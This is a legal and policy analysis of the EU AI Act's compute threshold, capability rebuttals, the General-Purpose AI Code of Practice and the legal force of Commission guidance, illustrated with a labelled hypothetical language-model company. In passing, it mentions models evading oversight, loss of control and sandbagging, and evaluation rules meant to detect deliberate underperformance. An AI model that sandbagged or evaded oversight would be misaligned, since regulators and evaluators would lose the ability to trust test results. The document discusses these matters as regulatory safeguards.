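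Commentators on the DMA disagree about how much the exact standard matters. Wolters Kluwer's post interprets "manifestly" to require unmistakably clear evidence that needs no further proof, and expresses doubt that ByteDance's preferred reading would make the test much easier to meet. But the post is sympathetic to companies that have to guess, in a single filing, how much evidence the Commission will expect.

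Schrepel objects more broadly that the DMA, as the Advocate General reads it, reverses two rules of ordinary EU competition law, under which the authority has to prove its case and the company can bring new evidence to court. Schrepel also searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling. The Commission has therefore adopted a standard with very little case law and applied it to models that may not exist yet.

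### An invented case: a model for under-served languages

A hypothetical European company wants to build a language model for twelve languages that existing models handle badly, such as Maltese, Basque and Northern Sámi. These languages have too little text to train a large model, so the company will machine-translate English text into them. It plans to train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, half of them translations that it will keep private.

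| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Translation by a model with 50 billion parameters, which reads 5 trillion tokens and writes 5 trillion | 2 × (50 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| Post-training | Company's estimate | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | | **1.4 × 10^25** |

The company has to notify the Commission before training begins. It expects its model to be far less capable than the leading models, so it files a rebuttal based on capability.

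The company's file starts with the compute estimate. The total is only 40% above the threshold and about a third of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The company might add that, with the 30% margin of error the Commission allows, the true figure could be as low as 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP. It would still have to notify the Commission, but these figures support its claim that the model is a marginal case.

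The company then bases its scaling analysis on three pilot models, trained with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which had measured losses of 2.50, 2.34 and 2.21. These losses fit a curve with a floor of 1.70, and the loss above that floor shrinks by a fifth each time compute grows tenfold. Extending the curve to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP gives an expected loss of about 2.02.

The company then forecasts benchmark scores and compares them with those of the best models available on the day it notifies.

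| Test | Forecast | Plausible range | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level science questions | 58% | 48–68% | 88–93% |
| Programming tasks | 35% | 22–50% | 75–84% |
| Reading comprehension in the twelve languages | 86% | 81–90% | 62–74% |

The rest of the file describes a model that will handle only text, take in at most 32,000 tokens at a time and have no training in tool use. After pre-training, the company will train it to follow instructions but will not use reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics or programming.

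This is a respectable case because even the top of each range for science and programming is well below the leading models. A gap like that could call the presumption into question with a high degree of plausibility, but the Commission could challenge the case on several points.

The last row of the table is the most awkward. The company is building the model to beat the leading models in twelve languages, and it expects to succeed. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, but doesn't specify whether a model must match them overall or only in some respect. An overall comparison makes more sense, because otherwise any good specialist model above the threshold would count as one of the most advanced, but the guidelines don't settle the point. The Commission could also argue that a model fluent in a neglected language creates its own risks,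 such as making fraud or propaganda easier where few people are prepared for it.

The choice of tests is another weak point. The Commission names no benchmarks, so the company picks its own, and it has an obvious reason to pick ones on which its model does badly. An official might ask about persuasion, biology or long agentic tasks. The company can reduce the risk of appearing selective by including many well-known tests and explaining why it left others out. It could also ask the AI Office in advance which comparisons it would accept, though it has only two weeks to file once it knows the model will cross the threshold.

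The forecast is uncertain because the main run will use 120 times as much compute as the largest pilot. The curve also has three unknown constants, and the company has only three measurements, so the curve would fit them well even if it were the wrong shape. A fourth pilot at 10^24 FLOP would test the curve, but it would need about a twelfth as much compute as the main pre-training run. The analysis also predicts loss much better than it predicts scores. If a realistic range for the programming score were 22% to 80%, it would overlap with the leading models' scores, and the argument would probably fail.

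Post-training could also make the forecast wrong, because a few weeks of reinforcement learning might greatly improve the model's programming ability without adding much to its total compute. The company's plan not to do such training is therefore an important part of its case, but the Commission has to rely on the company's word for this.

The company would not strengthen its rebuttal by arguing that small language communities deserve good technology, which is true but has no bearing on the model's capabilities. The small number of people who speak these languages also wouldn't show that the model can't have a significant effect on the EU market, because half of the training text is ordinary, mostly English text, and people could use the model in English too.

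The company could file the forecasts now and send real test results during training, in the hope that the Commission will consider them. It should do this even if it expects to lose, because evidence that never reached the Commission may be useless in court. Alternatively, it could avoid the dispute by training on 6.5 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. With the other stages unchanged, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption would not apply, though the model would probably be somewhat worse.

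## What the Code of Practice says about capability and compute

A provider that accepts its classification, or whose rebuttal fails, must carry out the four duties in Article 55 of the Act. That article is short, and most of the practical detail is in the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in that chapter for companies that sign.

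The Code of Practice gives no definition of its own for high-impact capabilities, because the Commission's guidelines deal with which models are covered. An appendix reprints the definition in Article 3(64) without comment, and the glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading.

The chairs and vice-chairs did, however, assume that "only about 5-15 providers" would be covered, according to a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs. As examples of the most advanced models, they name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The Commission has never been so specific. They also ask the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

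This assumption affects how well the Code fits a weaker model. If the compute presumption covers a model well behind the leading ones, its developer faces commitments that the drafters wrote with a handful of leading companies in mind. Small and medium-sized companies can report in less detail, but most of the commitments are the same for everyone.

### Abilities that can be sources of risk

The chapter lists fourteen kinds of ability that could lead to systemic risk. Some are obviously dangerous, such as offensive hacking, help with chemical or biological weapons, and manipulating people. Several concern a model's independence, including long-term planning, evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. Others are ordinary, such as processing images and audio or using software tools.

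A provider can use this list as a checklist when choosing benchmarks for a rebuttal. But it would be a poor test for high-impact capabilities, because many modest models can process images and the list sets no minimum performance level for any item.

The Code of Practice also separates capabilities from *propensities*, which are a model's tendencies, and *affordances*, which come from how and where people use it. For example, the ability to write a convincing lie is a capability, a tendency to lie is a propensity, and access to a million people's email accounts is an affordance.

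The Code of Practice treats skill with tools as a capability and access to them as an affordance. The Commission is less careful about this distinction in paragraph 35 of its guidelines, which includes the tools a model is expected to use among the information that may bear on its capabilities. The Code's approach is better for a rebuttal, because a provider could quickly give tools to a model that lacks them.

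Signatories must assess four "specified" risks for every model the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
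- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks in the areas that Article 3(65) names. They can leave out a risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because the drafters treat that specificity as essential to systemic risk. They cannot leave out any of the four specified risks on that ground. A provider with a mediocre model above 10^25 FLOP must still analyse whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, though it may well conclude that the risk is very small.

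### Risk tiers

Capability carries the most weight in Measure 4.1, which covers how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory may also include other metrics in the definitions, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk.

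For cyber offence, a company might set these tiers (an invented example):

1. The model solves half of a set of beginners' hacking exercises.
2. It finds and exploits a new flaw in widely used software with an expert's help.
3. It takes over a simulated company network without help in at least one attempt in ten.

If the company's best model is at tier 2, the company must describe the protections that tier requires and estimate when one of its models will reach tier 3. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and safeguards can fail. Once a model reaches tier 3, the company needs a fourth tier.

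These tiers measure something different from the high-impact capabilities defined in Article 3(64). When a competitor releases a better model, the standard for high-impact capabilities rises, but a company's tier 3 does not change. A model could therefore reach a dangerous tier after it is no longer among the most advanced. Another model could be the best in the world at mathematics and law and still be at the bottom of every tier.

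Each company also writes its own tiers, so "tier 2" at one company is hard to compare with "tier 2" at another. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still partly define safety, and even "frontier", by their own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would help officials see where two companies differ, but officials would still have to decide which one had set its tiers too high.

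The tests behind the tiers also vary. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Joint Research Centre has proposed a more uniform approach for the same four risks that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks and has regulators reserve the most resource-intensive evaluations for some models. The Centre acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still developing.

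### Where compute appears

The Safety and Security Chapter contains no FLOP figure. Once a model is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a signatory's commitments are the same whether training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or fifty times as much.

The Code mentions training compute mainly as a possible trigger for tests during development. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance. They justify these points in their Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how they manage risk. The points can be defined by training compute, time, stage of development, user access, compute used to run the model, or affordances.

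The model in the earlier example needs 2.34 × 10^25 FLOP over 68 days. If the company tests it at a quarter, half and all of that compute, the tests fall on days 17, 34 and 68. Because the compute doubles between tests, the model goes almost five weeks without a test before the final one. A company worried about sudden gains might therefore also test it every two weeks.

Earlier drafts appear to have suggested steps measured in *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a new training method gets the same results with half the operations, 5 × 10^24 FLOP used with that method counts as 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. This tracks capability better than a raw count does, but it requires an estimate of how much the method helps, and two engineers at the same company could easily disagree about that.

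The final text refers simply to training compute and leaves the size of the steps to the company. The drafters' closing statement doesn't explain this change, and mentions difficult trade-offs and legal constraints only in general terms. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says in its introduction that the drafters had concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code. Dropping effective compute, which is hard to measure, would fit that aim. A company can still use it.

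The Code also covers inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, which the 10^25 threshold does not count. Signatories must consider it when they assess risks, and must test their models with enough of it to see what the models can do. A large increase in inference compute can also require a new report to the AI Office.

Measure 7.5 requires signatories to tell the Commission's AI Office about developments that materially change the risk landscape, such as new scaling laws or architectures that get much more out of the same compute. If the Office reads these reports carefully, they could give it better evidence than most outsiders have on how well training compute still indicates capability across models.

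### Models judged "similarly safe or safer"

A signatory can avoid some of the work for a model that is no riskier than one it already understands. The older model is the "safe reference model". It must meet three conditions:

- It either came onto the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office.
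- The signatory knows enough about it, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model, one risk at a time. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

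In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker uses Anthropic's models to explain the clause. The speaker says that if Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it can put most of its effort into Opus and would have "very few specific things to do" for the smaller two.

That claim is slightly overstated. For a similarly safe model, a signatory doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators, give outside researchers free access or publish a summary of its report. It can also skip the six-monthly report updates if the model qualifies as similarly safe for every risk the signatory has identified. But the signatory still has to identify and analyse the risks, run its own tests on the model, report to the AI Office before release and report serious incidents. Much of the reduction in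 work probably comes from another rule, which lets signatories reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

The clause seems to have changed during drafting. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Another version of the template calls this section "Safely derived models", which was probably the third draft's term. The older name suggests that the new model had to be derived from the reference model, but the final text does not require the two models to be related.

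This is one of several comparisons between models in the Code, and none of them uses the standard in Article 3(64).

| Rule | What the model is compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(64) of the Act | The most advanced general-purpose models | A model that matches or exceeds them has high-impact capabilities |
| Similarly safe or safer models | A reference model the signatory knows well | A model that is no riskier needs less outside scrutiny |
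| Security exemption (Commitment 6) | Any model whose weights are free to download | A less capable model needs no security measures under the Code |
| Six-monthly updates (Measure 7.6) | The signatory's own models on the market | Its most capable ones need regular new reports |

Suppose a company's new model gets the same scores as the best model in the world, which the company released a month earlier. The new model has high-impact capabilities because it matches the most advanced models. It may also be "similarly safe", because it scores no higher than the earlier model, which is its reference model. Both can be true because the relief reduces the duties on a model without changing its classification.

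A signatory may also use a reference model that it released before July 2025, even if that model never went through the Code's assessment. As the frontier advances, new models that only match the leading models of mid-2025 could qualify for this relief and also lack high-impact capabilities. For those models, the relief would partly substitute for a rebuttal, and the signatory could apply it without waiting for a Commission decision.

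But it works much better for established companies than for newcomers. Under the Code, a signatory counts as knowing enough about its own models. It counts as knowing enough about a competitor's model only if it has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights. OpenAI can compare a small new model with its own flagship. The invented company in the previous section, with its first model for twelve neglected languages, has no flagship and lacks the required access to anyone else's. Its model might still need outside evaluators even if it were far less capable than OpenAI's small one.

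The security exemption would suit that company better, because the company can test a downloadable model as thoroughly as it likes. The exemption rests on the reasoning that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The Code doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse at everything. The company's model might be worse than an open model at science and programming but better in Maltese. The phrase "match or exceed" in Article 3(64) has the same ambiguity.

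### Using Code evaluations in a rebuttal

The evaluations that signatories run under the Code would make good evidence in a rebuttal, but most of them come too late. A rebuttal has to accompany the notification, which may be due before training starts. For the company that approves its training plan on 1 February and notifies the Commission on 15 February, the calendar looks like this:

| Step | Timing |
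|---|---|
| Notification, with any rebuttal | 15 February |
| Safety and Security Framework confirmed | By 15 March, four weeks after notification |
| Lighter-touch evaluations | At the company's chosen trigger points, from March onwards |
| Full risk assessment | Before the September release |
| Model Report to the AI Office | By the release |

The AI Office may accept the last item up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Article 52(1) allows two weeks for notification, but Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for testing most risks, so even a company with a finished model would struggle to fit a full evaluation into the notification period.

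Later results could still help if the Commission considers new information or the provider asks it to reassess a designation. A company that already has a model in the class can also use that model's results straight away to help forecast a new model's capabilities.

The content of the evaluations is a harder problem than their timing. They measure dangerous abilities, but a capability argument requires a comparison with the most advanced models across a broad range of abilities. A low score for biological weapons doesn't show that a model is worse than those models at programming. Signatories also don't have to test competitors' models, so a report may contain nothing to compare the scores with.

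The Code's testing standard is the part that carries over best to rebuttals, for which the Commission doesn't specify one. Under the Code, evaluators must try hard to bring out everything a model can do, and guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They must have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which matters because mitigations don't count in a rebuttal. The report to the AI Office must describe how they ran the tests and include random samples of the model's answers. Following these rules in a rebuttal would make it hard to accuse a provider of making its model look weaker than it is.

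The Code also bears on whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data counts as a mitigation when a provider seeks to rebut the presumption. Measure 5.1 lists "filtering and cleaning training data" among its examples of safety mitigations. This supports the Commission's side if a provider argues that its model poses no biological risk because it was not trained on virology papers. The provider could reply that the measure's example of data to filter is data that gives a model bad tendencies, not data that gives it knowledge.

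Signing the Code can also create evidence against a provider. In its Framework, a signatory estimates when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. In each Model Report, it describes how its more advanced future models may differ in capability. A company that tells the AI Office its next model will be far better at hacking will have trouble arguing a month later that the model will be unremarkable.

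### Who signed

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it has the same commitments as the others on capability and compute but must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

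Meta declined to sign the code, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. Meta's absence is notable because outside estimates put its Llama 3.1 405B well above the compute threshold. Companies that haven't signed still have the duties in Article 55 and must show compliance by other means.

The number of signatories is slightly uncertain. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter item from February, gives the number as 29. Some companies may have withdrawn, which the European Commission's FAQ on the Code says they can do at any time, or the newsletter's figure may reflect a different way of counting.

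Readers can also learn little about a company's models from its signature. The Commission says that the safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models, but a company can sign the whole Code without having such a model. There is no public list of models with systemic risk, and the list of signatories is not a substitute for one.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, thought the final text narrowed the scope of the Act. They also complained that Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full text. By contrast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the Code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

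### Guidance since signing

Since February 2026, signatories have met in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, which covered "marginal-risk clauses" in companies' frameworks. Under such a clause, a company might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing increasingly capable models that may be unsafe. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

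This position fits the rules on reference models. A signatory can't justify a risky model by comparing it with a competitor's equally risky one, because there must be no reason to consider a reference model's risks unacceptable.

At the same meeting, the AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how people use models after release. This information could reveal abilities that the tests missed and give a signatory reason to reconsider which risk tier its model has reached.

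The Commission has also published detailed material on parts of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from October, interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company and includes a checklist. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Nothing similar seems to exist yet on where to set risk tiers, how to choose compute triggers or which benchmarks to use with a reference model. The AI Office can issue such guidance at any time. It also plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027.

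## The legal weight of the guidelines and the Code

Neither the guidelines nor the Code is law. A company that disregards both does not break the AI Act by doing so, though it will probably have more trouble with the Commission. The Commission can't freely disregard its own guidelines, because EU courts expect public authorities to follow the rules they publish about their own conduct.

### What the guidelines can bind

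Article 96(1) of the Act gives the guidelines no binding force. The European Commission accepts this in paragraph 9 of the guidelines, though it will base its enforcement on them. It also says it must always assess each case individually, which leaves it some room to depart from the guidelines.

A provider can therefore reject part of the guidelines and argue from the Act instead. It might, for example, leave the compute used to generate private synthetic data out of its total, on the grounds that generating data is not training. That argument is weak because recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. But the provider would infringe the Act by failing to notify the Commission of a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, not by making a weak argument.

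Lawyers call texts like the guidelines *soft law*, meaning non-binding rules that officials and courts still use. The leading judgment on how national courts should treat them is *Grimaldi* (Case C-322/88), which the Court of Justice decided in 1989. Salvatore Grimaldi wanted a Belgian court to recognise his hand condition as an occupational disease, and Commission recommendations supported his claim. The Court of Justice held that recommendations create no enforceable rights for individuals, but that national courts are "bound to take them into consideration", particularly where they help to interpret national measures or supplement binding EU law.

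In 2021, the Court applied the same duty to a recommendation that the European Banking Authority had sent to Bulgaria's central bank. Hubkova (2021) criticises the judgment for referring to *Grimaldi* "quite mechanically" and finds its account of the recommendation's legal effects confused. The criticism is fair, because a duty to consider a text leaves open how much weight a judge should give it.

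National courts will rarely have to decide questions about Chapter V, because only the Commission enforces it. They might still face one in a private dispute, for example if a German software company sues its supplier for withholding a model's documentation and the supplier replies that the model is not general-purpose. The court would probably have to consider the Commission's 10^23 FLOP marker, but could disagree with it or ask the Court of Justice to interpret Article 3(63).

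### How the Commission limits its own discretion

The more useful case law for providers concerns the Commission itself. In the Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), companies challenged their fines for running a cartel in district heating pipes. The Commission had calculated the fines using guidelines it published after the cartel ended. The Court held that an authority limits its own discretion when it publishes such rules and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them, it may breach general principles of EU law such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations, which lets people rely on clear assurances from an authority.

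The pipe companies still lost. They had expected the lower fines that were usual before the new guidelines, but the Court thought they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise them.

Smulders (2009) traces the same reasoning through later competition cases. In one, the judges explained that guidelines have legal effects because of "their adoption and publication by the Commission", not because they are rules of law. In another, the judges called guidelines "rules of practice". The Commission can depart from such rules in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment.

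These effects depend on adoption and publication, so a provider should check which version it is relying on. According to its title, the July 2025 text is a draft whose content the Commission had approved. Anyone relying on its exact wording should compare it with the version published in the official languages.

In *Kotnik* (2016), a case about Slovenian bank rescues, the Court of Justice held that a Commission communication on state aid to banks bound the Commission but not the member states. Under the communication, shareholders and some creditors would normally have to bear losses before the Commission would allow aid. The Court also held that the Commission still had to examine any exceptional circumstances that a state put forward, so it could not reject a plan just because it departed from the communication.

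These cases fit the AI Act only partly. They concern fines and state aid, where the Commission has a lot of discretion and can promise to use it in a particular way. Under the Act, the Commission also has discretion over whom to fine and how much. But it has none over what "cumulative" compute or "high-impact capabilities" means, because those are questions of law for the Court. The guidelines can therefore protect a provider if the Commission changes its mind, but not if the Court decides that the Commission misread the Act.

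### Challenging the guidelines in court

A company can hardly ever challenge the guidelines directly in court. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU courts can annul acts intended to have legal effects on third parties, but not recommendations or opinions.

Belgium tested this limit in 2014 by challenging a Commission recommendation on online gambling. It argued that the recommendation was a "hidden directive", because member states would feel obliged to follow it and national courts would have to consider it. The General Court rejected the case as inadmissible, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2018. The case note *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review* explains that neither the recommendation's detailed content nor its publication in the part of the Official Journal used for legislation made any difference.

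A Commission text can have legal effects even if it is labelled as guidance. In 1993, the Court annulled a Commission communication on state-owned companies because it imposed reporting duties that the underlying directive did not contain. A provider might argue that the Commission did something similar by adding the word "manifestly" to the rebuttal test. But the Commission explicitly states that its guidelines don't bind providers, and the provider would also have to show that they directly concern it. The two-month deadline for a challenge has almost certainly passed too.

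Indirect challenges are more realistic. A national court can ask the Court of Justice whether a non-binding EU act is valid, and in the Bulgarian banking case the Court declared part of the recommendation invalid. More importantly for AI companies, a provider that challenges a decision about its own model in court can argue that the guidelines behind the decision are unlawful. The pipe companies argued this about the fining guidelines, and the judges considered the argument but rejected it.

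### A provider that relied on the 30% margin

Suppose a company estimates in good faith that training its model took 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It documents its method and doesn't notify the European Commission. Officials later review its records and calculate 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Their figure is 28% higher than the company's, so the estimate was within the 30% margin that the Commission allows in paragraph 123.

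The company has a good defence against a fine for failing to notify. It used a margin that the Commission published for companies to use, so a fine would be hard to reconcile with *Dansk Rørindustri*, especially if the Commission had accepted similar errors from others. The Commission would also find it hard to show the intent or negligence that a fine requires, because the company was as accurate as the Commission had asked it to be.

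Relying on the regulator's own text is also much safer than relying on a lawyer's advice. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company couldn't escape a cartel fine merely because its lawyers had wrongly told it that its conduct was legal.

But the defence would fail if, for example, an internal email showed that the company's engineers had expected a figure above the threshold.

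The defence also doesn't keep the model out of the class, even though the guidelines would protect the company from punishment for the past. The presumption in Article 51(2) depends on how much compute the training used, not how much the company thought it used. EU courts don't protect an expectation that contradicts a clear rule in the legislation, and "greater than 10^25" is clear. Once the company learns the better figure, it should notify the Commission within two weeks and start carrying out the extra duties.

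The Commission could also change the margin. Under paragraph 116, it will review the guidelines as soon as practical experience or developments in technology, society or the market make this necessary, taking into account enforcement and rulings by the Court of Justice. It may then amend or withdraw the guidelines. It sets no date for a review and promises no transition period.

If the Commission cut the margin to 10%, companies would have to use the new figure for later estimates. Applying it to an estimate from the previous year would be much harder to defend. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court let the Commission apply new guidelines to old conduct. That case was different because the pipe companies knew that running a cartel was illegal, and only the size of the fine had changed. The AI company would be punished for something the Commission had told it was acceptable.

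### A provider that disputes the rebuttal standard

The Commission might reject a company's rebuttal because its arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The company might think this standard is stricter than the one in Article 52(2).

The company should challenge the rejection rather than the guidelines. It would argue that the Commission misread Article 52(2), and could add that paragraph 37 of the guidelines is unlawful. The judges would interpret the article themselves. They might find the Commission's reading persuasive, but its publication in guidelines would not make it more correct.

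The company could also rely on *Kotnik*. The decision would be vulnerable to challenge if the Commission had rejected the file only because it lacked an item mentioned in the guidelines, without considering what was unusual about the model.

Some parts of the guidelines would help the company. The Commission accepts forecasts as evidence, so it could not easily reject a file just for containing forecasts. It would also struggle to justify demanding conclusive proof from this company after publishing a lower standard for everyone.

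The principle of equal treatment is harder for a company to rely on. If the Commission had accepted weaker evidence from a competitor, the company could demand the same treatment. But the Commission doesn't have to publish its decisions on rebuttals, so the company may never find out about the competitor's case.

A provider writing its rebuttal should still try to meet the "manifestly" standard and save its objection to the standard for court, because winning on the evidence is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit.

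### How the Code acquired its legal effect

Independent experts drafted the Code, so on its own it had no more official status than any other expert report. Its legal effect depends on an assessment under Article 56(6) of whether it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The Commission issued a favourable opinion of the Code on 1 August 2025, the day before those duties began to apply, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The European AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the assessment covered the Code's twelve commitments, including those on documentation, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

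The assessment covers the Code, not the companies that sign it. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but they still have to follow it, and the Commission can still find that they have breached the Act.

Both articles also mention an "approved" code, which raised the question in 2025 of whether the Code qualified. Article 56(6) then provided for an assessment of adequacy and, separately, for the Commission to "approve" a code through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying a law uniformly. On a strict reading, the Code had been assessed as adequate but not approved. The Commission treated the assessment as enough, and the EU legislators have since supported this reading by stating in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. The recital refers to Articles 53(4) and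 54(2), but Article 54(2) concerns authorised representatives, so the legislators must have meant Article 55(2).

The Code covers the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). It does not help with classification, and the duty to notify comes from Article 52. A company could carry out every commitment in the Code and still be fined for failing to notify the Commission that its model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

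### Why a harmonised standard would be stronger

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the Commission must treat it as meeting its legal duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Following the Code is only evidence of compliance, and the Commission can decide that the evidence is not good enough.

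If thieves stole a model's weights even though its provider had followed every security measure in the Code, the Commission could still conclude from the circumstances that the protection was inadequate under Article 55. If the provider had instead followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would first have to rebut the presumption of conformity. In practice, the Commission would probably be reluctant to punish a provider that had followed a Code the Commission itself had found adequate.

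The Act provides for four instruments that could fill in the details of Articles 53 and 55:

| Instrument | Who writes it | Effect | Position for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, for the current Code | Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance | In use since August 2025 |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity | None yet |
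| Common specifications (Article 41) | Commission | Providers that follow them get a presumption of conformity | None yet |
| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | Commission | They apply to all providers | None, because the Code was ready and adequate |

In paragraph 100, the European Commission calls a code of practice a temporary tool until standards are ready. That may take a long time, because the Commission does not appear to have requested a standard on general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus does little to change this. It adds a requirement for the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but only for the rules on high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, not those on general-purpose models in Chapter V.

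### What signing changes

The European Commission says on its web page about the Code that signing will reduce companies' administrative burden and give them more legal certainty than other methods of proving compliance. In paragraph 94 of the guidelines, it says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A signatory can therefore expect officials to ask whether it ran the evaluations it promised, rather than start by debating what Article 55 means by "state of the art".

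The European Commission also promised in its General FAQ that for the first year, until August 2026, it would assume good faith if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately. A signatory could probably rely on that promise if the Commission tried to fine it for a delay in, say, October 2025, but not for anything from 2 August 2026 onward.

Signing the Code may also reduce a fine. Article 101(1) of the Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount. In paragraph 96 of the guidelines, the Commission says more cautiously that it "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the provider has implemented them. Requiring implementation is sensible, because a company shouldn't get a smaller fine for promises it broke. But the Commission gives no percentages, so a company can't calculate how much signing would reduce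 a fine.

Under paragraph 95, companies that haven't signed the Code should show compliance by other means. They have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why the measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. They may also get more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what these companies do.

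A company that has never signed the Code might use its own method for testing biological risks. In its gap analysis, it might acknowledge that it doesn't use the outside evaluators the Code requires, but argue that a separate internal team does the job equally well. The AI Office could accept this or ask for evidence that the team is independent.

A company that rejects the Code may still have to compare its own measures with it point by point, so the Code is less voluntary than it sounds. But the Commission gives this gap analysis only as an example, so a company could explain its measures another way. It could also object if the Commission treated every difference from the Code as a breach, because the Act expressly allows other ways to comply.

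Companies can sign individual chapters of the Code, but they lose the benefits for any chapter they leave out. This was uncertain until the guidelines appeared. In *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola pointed out that the Act seemed to allow partial signing only for providers without systemic-risk models, and only if they left out the safety chapter. Yet xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the Commission accepted it. Gasiola saw arguments on both sides. Requiring companies to sign every chapter would prevent fragmentation, but it would conflict with the Code's voluntary nature and might deter some of them.

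A provider without a systemic-risk model may also sign the safety chapter (paragraph 97). Signing is therefore not an admission that the provider's model poses systemic risk, and the Commission should not treat a signature as an admission when assessing a rebuttal.

### The power that the Digital Omnibus removed

Until July 2026, the Commission could use an implementing act to give a code "general validity within the Union", a power that paragraph 99 of the guidelines still describes. The Act did not define the effect of general validity on companies that had not signed. General validity might have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance, or it might have changed very little. The Commission does not appear to have used the power.

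Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows this part of Article 56(6) as deleted. Copying the text without its colours makes the deleted sentences look as if they were still in force.

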